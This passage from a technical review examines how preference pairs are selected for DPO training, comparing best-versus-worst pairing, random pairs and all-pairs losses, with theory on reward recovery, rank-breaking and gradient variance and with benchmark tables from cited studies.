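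Xiao and colleagues' practical rule is to pair the best of all n responses with the worst of five chosen at random. On a normal distribution, the worst of five lies about 1.2σ below the mean, closer to μ − σ than to μ − 2σ, but the plateau is so broad that this should matter little. With this rule, all four models improved as n rose from 5 to 200, except that Llama-3-8B-Instruct dipped slightly after n = 100.

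The improvement requires eighty times as much sampling. With 400 responses per prompt, pairing the highest-scoring with one near μ − 2σ gave 49.1%, against 45.2% for the ordinary rule with five. The developers of SimPO, another DPO variant, had reported 48.2% for ordinary DPO with five responses and the same starting model, so the gain is about one to four points.

The findings are also weak evidence against the rule as most developers apply it. In a pool of four, like the one used for LLM-jp-4, the lowest score is on average only about 1σ below the mean, which is well within the plateau.

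Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, object more broadly to choosing pairs by reward score alone, because a pair that helps one model can harm another. They estimated the influence of each of 5,000 training pairs by checking how closely its gradient matched the average gradient on separate validation pairs, then split the pairs into three equal groups by influence. In two small models, the low-influence pairs worsened performance on new comparisons, the high-influence pairs led to overfitting, and the middle group worked best. Influence differs from the reward gap, so this doesn't confirm the μ − 2σ result, but it does mean that no fixed point on the reward scale is likely to be right for every model.

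### The widest gap against all pairs

In *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) applied DPO to a text-to-image model. They generated four images for each prompt, scored them with the reward model ImageReward, and trained on the pair with the largest score gap (the best and worst images), the pair with the smallest gap, or all six pairs. The model trained on the largest-gap pairs learned fastest and finished highest. Training on all six pairs came second, and training on the smallest-gap pairs came last.

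Chen and colleagues explain the result with four images that score 0.9, 0.1, 0.07 and 0.05. Only the first stands out, so three of the six pairs are near-ties among the other three images, and DPO treats them as real preferences. The example shows why adding every pair can hurt, but it depends on using all K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Cross pairs, which GroupDPO uses for text, leave out the comparisons within each group.

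The middle images may still be useful. Chen and colleagues' own loss, which trains on all four images and weights each by how far its score is from the group's average, did better than the largest-gap pair. The middle responses in a pool can also affect what reward function the model learns, and a test of final image quality can't isolate that effect.

### Compromises

Some pipelines keep a few pairs instead of one. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at Huawei for a model that answers questions about images. The pipeline draws 32 responses per prompt, and a judge scores each against a checklist written for that question. A preferred response must meet nearly all the essential items, and a rejected one must clearly fall short on them. The reward gap between the two must also reach a set minimum. From the pairs that remain,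 the pipeline keeps the four with the widest gaps, but uses no response more than twice.

Without the checklist rules, the four widest gaps in the six-response example would be A–F, B–F, A–E and either C–F or A–D, which are tied. Either way, one response would appear in three pairs. Under the limit, B–E replaces the fourth pair, so the two best responses are each paired with the two worst.

Yu and colleagues tested these choices on their own benchmark:

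| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method, widest gaps | 61.01 |
| Random pairs above the minimum gap | 60.76 |
| Narrowest gaps above the minimum | 59.96 |
| Widest gaps, no limit on reuse | 59.34 |
| No rules about essential items | 58.36 |

Once every pair has met the minimum gap, choosing the pair with the widest gap adds only 0.25 points over choosing at random. The limit on reuse adds 1.67 points, and the rules about essential items add 2.65. The scoring method mattered even more in a separate test on three public benchmarks. Training on pairs based only on final answers lowered the model's average from 81.14 to 75.82, while training on pairs based on the checklists raised it to 82.69.

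*Q-Reflector* (2026), which trains a model to judge whether an action on a computer screen had the intended effect, uses a simpler compromise. It samples five responses, checks whether each final verdict is right, and pairs at most two of the wrong responses with a correct one each. It takes the wrong responses in the order the model generated them, not by difficulty. This produced 559 pairs from 880 training examples.

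### Pair rules in released models

Not all open model recipes pair the best response with the worst. The early and influential recipe for the chat model Zephyr used the highest-rated of four responses as preferred and a random one of the other three as rejected. Pace and colleagues copied this recipe for one of their datasets. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes ranking several responses per prompt, at first with a language model as judge and later with a reward model, then choosing one preferred and one rejected response. The responses came from several models for variety, or from the team's best model alone to make the comparisons harder.

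*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of fully open models, gives the clearest reason for picking the worst response. Its developers tried to update an older data pipeline by replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge and using newer models to write the responses. The new data gave worse results than the old. They then deliberately lowered the quality of the rejected responses by including answers from weaker models in every pool and always rejecting the worst response. This is compatible with the findings of Xiao and colleagues, whose problem arose with hundreds of responses from a single model. Olmo 3's developers were dealing with the opposite danger, a pool whose responses are all about equally good.

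The Olmo 3 developers made some of their pairs without scoring responses. A large model, Qwen3 32B, writes the preferred response and a very small one, Qwen3 0.6B, writes the rejected one. The idea comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which proposes that a model can learn from the difference in quality within a pair even when neither response is good. In one test, DPO on pairs with different numbers of bold section headings made a model write more sections, even when both responses in a pair fell short individually. However, larger models tend to write longer answers, and the Olmo 3 developers found that their pairs favoured length as well as quality.

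It is uncertain how much the quality difference itself contributes. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on reasoning problems, using every combination of correct and incorrect responses as preferred and rejected. The best and worst combinations differed by only 1.1 points, and even pairs in which both responses were incorrect improved the model. Variety in the data may matter too. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), data from many pairs of models gave an average gain of 1.45% across seven benchmarks, compared with 0.55% for the average single pair. However, most of that advantage came from one benchmark.

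## What is lost when the other pairs are dropped

When each prompt has eight responses, pairing only the best with the worst uses one of the 28 possible pairs. Leng and colleagues argue that this discards useful supervision. That can mean that the model is rarely trained on responses of middling quality, that the data give a less precise estimate of reward differences, or that each training step is noisier. These claims need separate tests because evidence for one provides little support for the others.

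### Coverage of the reward scale

Suppose a pipeline samples N responses independently and ranks them by reward without errors or ties. A response's quantile is the share of the model's responses with a lower reward. The best of N responses has a quantile below F only if all N do, which happens with probability F^N. If the best response is always the preferred one in the pair, the chance that the preferred response falls between the 25th and 75th percentiles is therefore 0.75^N − 0.25^N. This is 50% for N = 2 but only 10% for N = 8.

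Training on all pairs restores the middle. Any two responses in the pool are two independent draws, so each of the 28 pairs has the same distribution as a pair from a pool of two. The same calculation works for other rules:

| Pairs used | Preferred response in the middle half | Rejected response in the middle half |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, any pool size | 50% | 50% |
| Cross pairs, best four against worst four | 50% | 50% |
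| Best against a random other response, pool of 8 | 10% | 56% |
| Best-versus-worst, pool of 4 | 31% | 31% |
| Best-versus-worst, pool of 8 | 10% | 10% |
| Best-versus-worst, pool of 16 | 1% | 1% |

In a pool of four, the loss of coverage is moderate. In a pool of sixteen it is almost total.

### What reward function the pairs imply

Missing the middle of the scale need not change what a model would learn from unlimited data. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) showed in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the Bradley-Terry model fits exactly when the preferred and rejected responses come independently from two distributions, p₊ and p₋. The odds that y is the preferred response in a pair {y, y′} are then p₊(y)p₋(y′) to p₊(y′)p₋(y). These are the Bradley-Terry odds for the reward

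r(y) = log [p₊(y) / p₋(y)] + constant

In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), the same researchers work out this target for the best and worst of N responses. They begin with an idealised version in which the preferred response is the best of one pool and the rejected response is the worst of a separate pool. On a continuous reward scale, the best response has density N·F^(N−1) at quantile F, and the worst has density N·(1 − F)^(N−1). The logarithm of their ratio is

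r = (N − 1) · log [F / (1 − F)]

Changing the pool size N only rescales the target. The target at N = 8 is seven times the target at N = 2 and ranks all responses, including those in the middle, in the same order. With unlimited data, best-versus-worst selection therefore preserves the whole ranking. The target does not preserve the spacing between rewards at any N, because it depends only on quantiles. Two responses with close rewards end up far apart if the model produces many responses whose rewards fall between theirs.

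For DPO, the implicit score replaces r, so the ideal model would multiply the reference probabilities by (F/(1 − F))^((N−1)/β). With N = 8 and β = 0.5, the exponent is 14, and the probability of a response at the 90th percentile, relative to a median one, would grow by a factor of about 23 trillion. Real training runs stop long before reaching this target, so it describes the direction of training better than the end point.

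Real pipelines also take both responses from the same pool, so the Bradley-Terry model generally doesn't fit. The preferred response always has the higher reward, so any two responses appear in only one order, but the model gives the worse response some chance of winning for any finite reward difference. The loss therefore keeps falling as the margins widen and never reaches a minimum. With separate pools, the "rejected" response is sometimes the better one, and how often this happens determines how far apart the rewards should be. It happens in one pair in 6 for N = 2 and one in 12,870 for N = 8.

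Keeping more pairs does not solve this problem. An error-free scorer also gives all 28 pairs a fixed order, so an all-pairs loss has no finite minimum either.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that, if rewards stay within fixed bounds, the reward functions learned by the one-pool and two-pool versions differ by at most a constant times ρ^N. Here ρ is one minus the probability of sampling the best or the worst possible response, whichever is rarer. A language model has so many possible responses that ρ is practically 1, which makes the bound too loose to be useful for any realistic pool. It is still plausible that the two reward functions become nearly the same as N grows, because the maximum and minimum of a large random sample do become nearly independent, though more slowly.

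### Margin against connectivity

When data is limited, dropping the responses between the best and worst can matter. Pukdee and colleagues describe a trade-off between the margin, which is the difference between two responses' target rewards, and connectivity, which measures how well the training pairs cover the comparisons in the test. A larger N widens the margins roughly in proportion, so a learned reward function can be less accurate and still rank two responses correctly. But a larger N also concentrates the training pairs on fewer kinds of response.

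To define connectivity, take two candidate reward functions f and g, and write Δf for f(y) − f(y′). Then

λ = the smallest value, over all f and g, of E_train[(Δf − Δg)²] / E_test[(Δf − Δg)²]

When λ is small, two reward functions can differ substantially on the test pairs while being almost the same on the training pairs. For example, suppose f and g differ only by a constant added to the reward of every response in the middle half of the scale. This difference shows up only in pairs with exactly one response from that half. These make up 50% of pairs at N = 2, but 19% of best-versus-worst pairs at N = 8 and 2% at N = 16.

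The theory supports the trade-off less strongly than this example does. Pukdee and colleagues prove a lower bound on λ that shrinks exponentially with N, but this doesn't show that λ shrinks. Their upper bounds contain a term that stays fixed as N grows. When the rejected response is an independent random draw, λ may not vanish, since responses of every quality are still paired with a top response. For best-versus-worst pairs, the percentages above show directly that responses of middling quality drop out.

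A bound on test accuracy combines the two effects. Its penalty is proportional to 1/(N²λ) and also shrinks as the number of training pairs rises, which suggests using a large N when pairs are scarce. However, the bound assumes a cap on the size of the rewards, and the cap must rise with N because the margins do. One factor in the penalty grows exponentially with that cap and can cancel the benefit of dividing by N², so the practical advice rests mainly on the experiments.

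### Experiments with pool size

The first experiment used sixteen artificial items, with a small neural network defining the true rewards. Each training pair contained the best of N items and an independent random one. With few pairs, a larger N gave a more accurate reward model. From 8,192 pairs upwards, N = 2 did at least as well as larger values, and with 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10 percent. A version with independently drawn worst items showed the same pattern.

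In a second, more realistic experiment, Pukdee and colleagues sampled responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prompts from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and treated the scores of an existing reward model as the truth. They then trained a new reward model, a linear layer on top of a frozen Llama. Larger pools again helped when pairs were scarce. With many pairs, the pool sizes performed about equally, but N = 2 never overtook the others. Best-versus-worst pairs beat best-versus-random pairs when there were few pairs, and the two performed similarly when there were many.

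On realistic data, dropping the other pairs did no visible harm. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that connectivity mattered less there because their real test pairs, unlike the artificial ones, were not spread evenly over all possible responses. Training on 2,048 pairs from pools of sixteen gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs from pools of two, but it required sampling 32,768 responses instead of 16,384.

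The paper recommends a large N when labels are expensive, such as when people provide them, and a small N with more pairs when labels are cheap. Most DPO pipelines use an automated judge, so the second case applies to them. A pipeline that already has pools of sixteen responses could extract 120 pairs from each, all with the coverage of N = 2, but the experiments always take one pair from each pool and so don't test this option. They also stop at the reward model and don't measure the effect on a trained language model.

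The other advice is to sample more responses whose quality lies between those that the model most needs to tell apart, because this widens the margin between them. Pukdee and colleagues tested this on three datasets by making responses in a chosen band of scores more or less common, using 512 best-versus-random pairs from pools of four. For safety, adding low-scoring responses helped most and adding high-scoring ones hurt, as they had predicted. For mathematics, removing medium-scoring responses helped. They explain that the sampled responses were already strong, so the useful intermediate ones lay below the medium band. Their explanation is reasonable, but it means the advice is hard to apply without first knowing where the important comparisons lie on the score scale.

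### How much one comparison reveals

The analysis so far assumes a perfect scorer. If labels are noisy, pairs also differ in how much information they carry. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the better response wins with probability p = σ(d), where d is the true reward difference. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to d is 1 − p when the better response wins and −p when it loses. The variance of this derivative is the Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity:

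information about d = p(1 − p)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, one comparison gives p(1 − p) units of information about the reward difference between two responses, where p is the probability that the better one wins. This is 0.25 for two equal responses, 0.20 at a difference of 1 and 0.045 at a difference of 3. Estimating a difference near 3 therefore takes about 5.5 times as many comparisons as estimating one near zero with the same precision. The better response nearly always wins at that difference, so another win reveals little about whether the difference is 3 or 4.

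A wide gap between two responses makes the label more reliable, but it also means there was little doubt about which one would be preferred.

A reward model, however, doesn't estimate each difference separately. It learns a function that applies to all responses, and a wide gap can help with that. If the reward is a linear function θ·φ(y) of a response's features φ(y), one comparison contributes the information matrix

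p(1 − p) · (φ₁ − φ₂)(φ₁ − φ₂)ᵀ

*Reviving The Classics* (2025), which uses this formula to choose comparisons for reward modelling, concludes that an ideal pair has an uncertain outcome and responses with very different features. The two aims often conflict, because such responses tend to have different rewards, which makes the outcome less uncertain.

With only one feature, the information from a pair is proportional to d²·p(1 − p), where d is the difference in reward and p is the probability that the better response wins. This peaks at d ≈ 2.4, where p is 92%. If the true rewards in a pool of eight have a standard deviation of 1, the best and worst responses differ by about 2.8 on average. A pair with that difference has 96% of the maximum information, while a pair with the average difference between two random responses has 54%. If the standard deviation is 3, the figures are 3% and 83%.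 The best-versus-worst pair is therefore a good choice when the labels are noisy relative to the spread of rewards, but a poor one when they are precise.

These figures are for the case where someone chooses two responses and then obtains a fresh label. A best-versus-worst pipeline uses the same noisy scores to choose the pair and to label it, so it needs a different analysis.

### Breaking a ranking into pairs

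Statisticians have studied this problem as rank-breaking, which means turning rankings into pairs and treating the pairs as independent comparisons. They usually start with the Plackett-Luce model, which builds a ranking from the top by repeatedly choosing one of the remaining items with probability proportional to exp(reward). Adding one independent random error to each item's reward and sorting the results gives the same model if the errors follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve. The model therefore fairly describes a judge that makes one error per response.

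A method is consistent if its estimates approach the true rewards as the number of rankings grows. *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* (Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues, 2013) identified which ways of breaking full rankings into pairs are consistent. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) restates the rule. To be consistent, a method that pairs a position in the ranking with any lower position must pair it with every lower position and give those pairs equal weight.

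Using all pairs satisfies this rule, and so does pairing the best response with each of the others. Pairing only the best and worst responses fails in any pool of more than two, because it omits every other pair. Pairing only neighbours in the ranking also fails.

To see the error, suppose responses A, B and C have exp(reward) values of 4, 2 and 1. In a direct comparison, the odds that A beats C are 4 to 1. But A and C form the best-versus-worst pair only if B ranks between them. The ranking A, B, C has probability 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21, and C, B, A has probability 1/7 × 2/6 = 1/21, so the odds that A beats C are then 8 to 1.

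| Pair | True odds | Odds among all pairs | Odds among best-versus-worst pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| B against C | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| A against C | 4.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |

Best-versus-worst data exaggerate differences in reward by unequal amounts, but the better response still wins more often in every pair. The inconsistency therefore matters most to someone who needs the sizes of the rewards, and less for DPO, where β and the length of training already affect how far apart the implicit scores are.

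The rule also counts against some methods that use many pairs. If a pipeline ranks the pool, puts the top half in one group and the bottom half in another, and trains on the cross pairs, it never pairs first place with second. The cross pairs are then inconsistent as well, unless there is only one preferred response. (This doesn't apply when the groups are correct and incorrect answers, since no ranking produced them.)

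Discarding valid comparisons can improve an estimate. Khetan and Oh consider a partial ranking of six items that implies thirteen pairwise comparisons. Using all thirteen with equal weight gives inconsistent estimates. Only six are safe to use: the top item against the five others, and the fifth item against the sixth. The top and fifth items are "separators", meaning that every other item is known to rank above or below them. They also show that giving each separator's group of pairs its own weight can make the estimate more accurate.

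### What a whole ranking is worth

Even when all pairs give consistent estimates, they contain less information than their number suggests. If A ranks above B and B above C, the pair A–C adds no new fact. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compared two ways of learning a linear reward function from rankings of K responses. One maximises the Plackett-Luce probability of each whole ranking. The other splits each ranking into all its pairs, as InstructGPT did. Both converge to the true rewards, but the first has a smaller variance when there are many rankings. (Their finite-sample bound is actually worse for the whole-ranking method as K grows, which they attribute to a loose proof.)

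We can calculate the size of the difference for responses with nearly equal true rewards, where noise largely determines the ranking. The table shows the information from one Plackett-Luce ranking relative to the information from one random pair in that ranking, corrected for the exaggerated scale of the best-versus-worst estimates.

| Pool size | Best-versus-worst pair | All pairs | Whole ranking |
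|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 6.7 | 9.3 | 10.6 |
| 16 | 11.0 | 21.2 | 25.2 |

The 120 pairs from a pool of sixteen responses carry only about as much information as 21 random pairs from separate rankings. A single best-versus-worst pair keeps 93% of the information in all pairs for a pool of four, 72% for eight and 52% for sixteen. Responses near the middle of the ranking win about as many comparisons as they lose, so their contributions largely cancel. With three responses, the middle one's contributions cancel completely, so the best-versus-worst pair keeps all the information.

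Dropping the other pairs loses more when the judge is accurate and the responses differ clearly, because the winner of the widest pair is then almost certain in advance, while closer pairs still carry information. It also matters which features the pairs differ on. Zhu and colleagues measure estimation error relative to the feature differences that occur in the data, so their guarantee covers only features on which the paired responses differ. They construct a case with four possible responses in which some comparisons are so rare that choosing the response with the highest estimated reward falls short of the best one by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. Avoiding responses with uncertain rewards solves the problem. Using all pairs can reveal more of these feature differences than using one extreme pair, but neither can reveal a difference that is absent from the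 pool of responses.

### Noise in the gradient

The third claim concerns the training steps themselves. Leng and colleagues compare an all-pairs loss over the cross pairs with DPO on one preferred and one rejected response chosen at random. Let g_pair be the gradient from the random pair and g_all the average gradient over all P × N cross pairs. For a given pool, the average of g_pair over the random choice is exactly g_all, so both have the same overall mean μ. Their variances satisfy

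E‖g_pair − μ‖² = E‖g_all − μ‖² + E‖g_pair − g_all‖²

The last term can't be negative, so the all-pairs gradient never has higher variance than the gradient from one random pair. This is an instance of the Rao-Blackwell theorem, by which averaging out irrelevant randomness, here the choice of pair, can't make an estimate noisier. In the earlier six-response example, the single-pair gradient depends on which of the nine pairs is chosen, while the average over all nine is the same every time.

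The proof is correct, but it doesn't show how much averaging over pairs reduces the noise. If most of the noise comes from differences between prompts, or from which responses are in the pool, the reduction is small.

Nor does the proof cover best-versus-worst selection. That rule makes no random choice once the pool is scored, and its expected gradient differs from μ. At the start of training, when all weights are 0.5, best-versus-worst raises A against F, whereas the all-pairs loss raises the average of A, B and C against the average of D, E and F. Collecting more prompts doesn't make these directions the same. The identity above therefore can't show which is better, or even which has the lower variance. The same objection applies to the hardest pair. (Tian and colleagues' variance theorem in *RIMS* concerns a different loss.)

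Lower variance may not help if the useful part of the gradient also shrinks. In a simple model, each response's gradient has a useful part proportional to its reward plus independent noise, and the rewards are normally distributed. With eight responses split into two groups of four, averaging over all pairs that take one response from each group halves the standard deviation of the noise.

It also roughly halves the useful part, so the ratio between them hardly changes. With sixteen responses in two groups of eight, the ratio is about 22% better for the cross pairs than for the best-versus-worst pair. In this model, averaging helps mainly in larger pools.

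Leng and colleagues also recorded gradient norms while training a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, and found them lower and steadier with the all-pairs loss than with random pairs. As they point out, a gradient's norm is not its variance, and averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter vector anyway. When they trained a model on best-versus-worst pairs, group losses had a smaller benchmark advantage over it than over random pairs.

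## Averaging the loss over all pairs

The simplest way to train on a whole pool is to compute the DPO loss for every pair and take the average. With P preferred and N rejected responses, the all-pairs loss is

L_all = (1/PN) · Σᵢ Σⱼ −log σ(sᵢ − sⱼ)

Here i runs over the preferred responses, j runs over the rejected ones, and s is the implicit score. This version uses only cross pairs. Some of the experiments below use all K(K−1)/2 pairs instead, which affects the results.

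### Where the weight goes

A plain average of losses isn't a plain average of gradients. Each pair keeps its own factor σ(−margin), so the gradient is

∇L_all = −(β/PN) · Σᵢ Σⱼ σ(sⱼ − sᵢ) · [∇ log π_θ(yᵢ|x) − ∇ log π_θ(yⱼ|x)]

In the six-response example, the nine weights add up to 3.39. C–D, the pair the model gets most wrong, has a weight of 0.71, which is 21% of the total. A–F has 0.10, or 3%. With equal weights, each pair would have 11%.

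Because each response belongs to three pairs, its three weights add up to a single coefficient, which shows how hard training pushes that response up or down. Leng and colleagues compare the all-pairs loss with a close relative, the Margin loss, which averages the implicit scores within each group before applying the sigmoid:

L_margin = −log σ(mean preferred score − mean rejected score)

In the example, the two means are 0.23 and −0.37, so the margin is 0.6 and the weight is 0.35. The loss splits this weight evenly among the responses in each group.

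| Response | Implicit score | Push, all-pairs loss | Push, Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (preferred) | 1.0 | 0.074 up | 0.118 up |
| B (preferred) | 0.2 | 0.125 up | 0.118 up |
| C (preferred) | −0.5 | 0.177 up | 0.118 up |
| D (rejected) | 0.4 | 0.179 down | 0.118 down |
| E (rejected) | −0.3 | 0.127 down | 0.118 down |
| F (rejected) | −1.2 | 0.070 down | 0.118 down |

The total gradient is about the same size under both losses, but the all-pairs loss concentrates it on C and D. It works like a soft version of the hardest-pair rule in which the other responses still contribute. The Margin loss, by contrast, averages the pair gradients uniformly.

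The Margin loss can therefore leave mistakes uncorrected. Suppose training raised A's implicit score from 1.0 to 7.0 and changed nothing else. The average margin would rise to 2.6 and the weight would drop to 0.07, so training would nearly stop, even though the model still ranked C below D. Under the all-pairs loss, the C–D pair would keep its weight of 0.71.

Before training, every implicit score is zero and the two losses have the same gradient. The gradients stay close while the scores are small. Leng and colleagues divide each log-ratio by the length of the response, so a response whose tokens have become 10% more likely on average has a score of only 0.19 at β = 2. At β = 15 the score would be 1.43. Small scores may be one reason they found little difference between the group losses.

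### Reward models and early ranking losses

Averaging over all pairs is older than DPO. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, used this averaging to train a reward model. When the developers instead shuffled the pairs from all their rankings into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass.

They attribute the overfitting to repetition. In a ranking of nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs, so training on shuffled pairs can use it in eight separate updates. They instead put all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch and averaged the loss over them. The reward model then had to process each response only once, and its accuracy on held-out comparisons improved greatly. *HRLAIF* (2024), which used AI feedback, later reported the same overfitting and solved it in the same way.

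As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out, averaging also keeps prompts with more responses from contributing more to the total loss simply because they form more pairs.

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, applied a loss over all pairs directly to the language model. They scored each response by its log-probability divided by its length, p, and used the loss

L_rank = Σ max(0, p_worse − p_better)

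with one term for every pair that the reward scores rank. They added an NLL term on the best response. Unlike DPO, the method has no reference model.

A pair in the right order contributes nothing to this loss, however narrow its margin, and a pair in the wrong order always has a weight of 1. If we used the example's implicit scores as p, B–D, C–E and C–D would each have a weight of 1, and the other twelve pairs would have a weight of 0. *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment* (2023) objects that a fixed weight of 1 may push the worse response down too hard. DPO's weight changes smoothly, so a serious misordering gets more weight than a slight one.

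On a dialogue dataset, Yuan and colleagues' method, RRHF, matched the average reward of PPO, the standard reinforcement learning method in RLHF. People who compared the two models' answers preferred RRHF's 27 times and PPO's 25 times, with 48 ties. A ranking loss over a pool of responses can therefore compete with reinforcement learning, but these results don't isolate the benefit of using every pair.

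### Many pairs, few responses

Eight preferred and eight rejected responses form 64 cross pairs, but the pairs aren't independent, because each response appears in eight of them. If the judge wrongly put C in the preferred group, three of the nine pairs in the example would be wrong. Those three pairs have 47% of the total weight, partly because the model scores C low, perhaps correctly. If the nine pairs were made from eighteen different responses, the same mistake would affect only one pair.

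A standard decomposition from statistics shows how much the overlap matters. Suppose that the responses in each group are independent draws, and that a pair's gradient is the sum of a fixed average, a part that depends on the preferred response, a part that depends on the rejected one, and a part specific to their combination. If the last three parts have variances a², b² and c², the average over all cross pairs has variance

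a²/P + b²/N + c²/(PN)

The last term shrinks with the number of pairs, while the other two shrink with the number of responses. At the start of training, every pair has the same weight and c² is zero, so 64 cross pairs from sixteen responses reduce the variance eightfold rather than 64-fold. At that point, eight pairs that use each response once give exactly the same gradient as all 64. In the six-response example, A–F, B–E and C–D would give the same gradient on the first step as all nine pairs. The additional pairs start to contribute only when the margins, and therefore the weights, begin to differ.

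*Scaling-up Empirical Risk Minimization* (Clémençon, Bellet and Colin, 2015) uses the same principle in its theory of learning from pairs. When each pair takes one item from each of two groups, the paper's guarantees depend on the size of the smaller group. This matters for mathematics problems, where a pool might contain one correct answer and seven incorrect ones, so that all seven correct-incorrect pairs share the same correct answer.

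Clémençon and colleagues also prove that training on a random sample of pairs can preserve the rate at which the error falls as the dataset grows. For a dataset of n items, a number of pairs proportional to n is enough, even though the number of possible pairs is proportional to n². *Doing well with less! On Sampling Techniques for Empirical Pairwise Loss Estimation/Minimization* (Davy, Clémençon and Laclau, 2026) extends this result to sampling that favours informative pairs. It shows that for a fixed number of pairs, sampling pairs from the whole dataset is better than picking a few items and forming every pair among them.

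That doesn't count against the all-pairs loss in DPO, because Davy and colleagues assume that evaluating pairs takes most of the computation. In DPO, nearly all the computation goes into running the language model on each response. Once the model has processed sixteen responses, computing the 64 margins takes only 64 subtractions. Using fewer pairs would save almost no computation unless it also left out some responses.

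Their method could be used to emphasise some pairs without changing the training objective. It samples informative pairs more often, then divides each sampled pair's loss by the pair's probability of being selected, so that on average the result equals the loss over all pairs. Davy and colleagues point out that hard-negative mining makes no such correction. The hardest-pair and best-versus-worst rules don't make it either, so they train the model towards a different objective rather than approximating the all-pairs loss with less computation.

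### Random pairs, extreme pairs and all pairs

In the most informative comparison for language models, Leng and colleagues collected responses from sixteen models, ranging from Qwen3-0.6B to gpt-oss-120b, and scored them with a reward model. They put the top eight responses to each prompt in a preferred group and the bottom eight in a rejected group, without ranking the responses within either group.

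The experiments started from three supervised fine-tuned models: a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and a 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1. Training used sixteen responses per prompt for the two smaller models and eight for the largest. The DPO and group losses in the table all include an NLL term. Each score is an average over fifteen tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding and instruction following. Gemma's average covers only thirteen because the model was too weak for two of the mathematics tests.

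| Training | Gemma 4B | Olmo 7B | Olmo 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None after fine-tuning | 27.9 | 39.0 | 47.3 |
| More fine-tuning, preferred responses only | 29.8 | 42.7 | 52.2 |
| DPO, random cross pair | 32.8 | 48.5 | 56.5 |
| DPO, best-versus-worst pair | 31.7 | 50.5 | 58.4 |
| Margin loss | 32.0 | 51.2 | 57.5 |
| All-pairs loss | 31.8 | 52.0 | 59.6 |

On the two Olmo models, the all-pairs loss outperforms a random pair by 3.5 and 3.1 points. Best-versus-worst selection achieves more than half of that improvement with a single pair, trailing the all-pairs loss by 1.5 and 1.2 points. On Gemma, the random pair performs best, and the other two methods perform nearly the same.

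Leng and colleagues conclude that training on groups consistently beats training on single pairs, including best-versus-worst pairs, though by less in that case. Their results are more mixed. On the 32B model, the Margin loss scored 0.9 points below best-versus-worst. On Gemma, training on a random pair beat the all-pairs loss at all four values of β they tried.

Some of these differences are fragile because they depend heavily on a single test. Nearly half of the all-pairs loss's advantage over best-versus-worst on the 7B model comes from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, where it scored 30.9 against 21.4. Most of the random pair's lead on Gemma comes from one coding test. The 32B result is more convincing because the all-pairs loss was ahead on all nine tests outside mathematics. In mathematics the two were almost equal, at 59.6 and 59.4.

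The tuning was also uneven. For the 4B and 7B models, Leng and colleagues tried β = 2, 5, 10 and 15 with the group losses and random pairs and reported the best result, but they ran best-versus-worst only at β = 2. This doesn't directly explain the all-pairs result on the 7B model, because all pairs also did best at β = 2. But 2 was the lowest value they tried, and both random pairs and all pairs did worse as β rose, so any of the methods might have done better with a lower value. The Margin loss did benefit from the search, scoring 51.2 at β = 15 but 49.8 at β = 2, which is below best-versus-worst. All 32B runs used β = 2, so that comparison is even, although nobody knows whether 2 was the best value for each method.

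The all-pairs loss also used more computation. Each run made one pass over the prompts, but with sixteen responses per prompt, the all-pairs loss trains on eight times as many responses as a single pair does. On the 32B model, it trains on four times as many. The experiment doesn't test the alternative of using the same computation on best-versus-worst pairs from more prompts. The group losses also apply the NLL term to more preferred responses, although fine-tuning on those responses alone did much worse than any of the preference methods.

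Leng and colleagues also tested online training, in which Qwen3-4B-Base made eight attempts at each mathematics problem and learned from the correct and incorrect ones. On six mathematics tests, training on a random pair averaged 45.7, the all-pairs loss 46.6 and the Margin loss 47.6. They reported each run's best checkpoint, chosen by its scores on mathematics tasks, which tends to inflate all the results. The experiment has no best-versus-worst pair because correctness doesn't rank the responses within a group. The order of the Margin and all-pairs losses is also reversed here, so the extra emphasis on misordered pairs isn't a reliable advantage.

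### Separate and merged comparisons in MPPO

In *MPPO*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2024) obtained a less favourable result for all pairs. They trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt, each scored by GPT-4. They replaced DPO's implicit score with p, the geometric mean of the model's probabilities for the tokens in a response. This score lies between 0 and 1 and needs no reference model.

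They compared three families of loss. Pointwise losses fit each response's p to its GPT-4 score separately, pairwise losses compare responses, and the listwise loss maximises the Plackett-Luce probability of the whole ranking. Some pairwise versions compute a loss for each comparison and add up the losses, while others add up the differences in p first and compute one loss on the total. MT-Bench gives a rating out of 10, and Arena-Hard gives a win rate against an early version of GPT-4.

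| Loss | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, cross-entropy | 4.38 | 12.8 |
| Pointwise, squared error | 4.43 | 13.1 |
| Best against one random other | 5.96 | 19.1 |
| Best against each other, separate | 5.84 | 5.1 |
| Best against each other, merged | 6.16 | 21.6 |
| All six pairs, separate | 5.72 | 14.6 |
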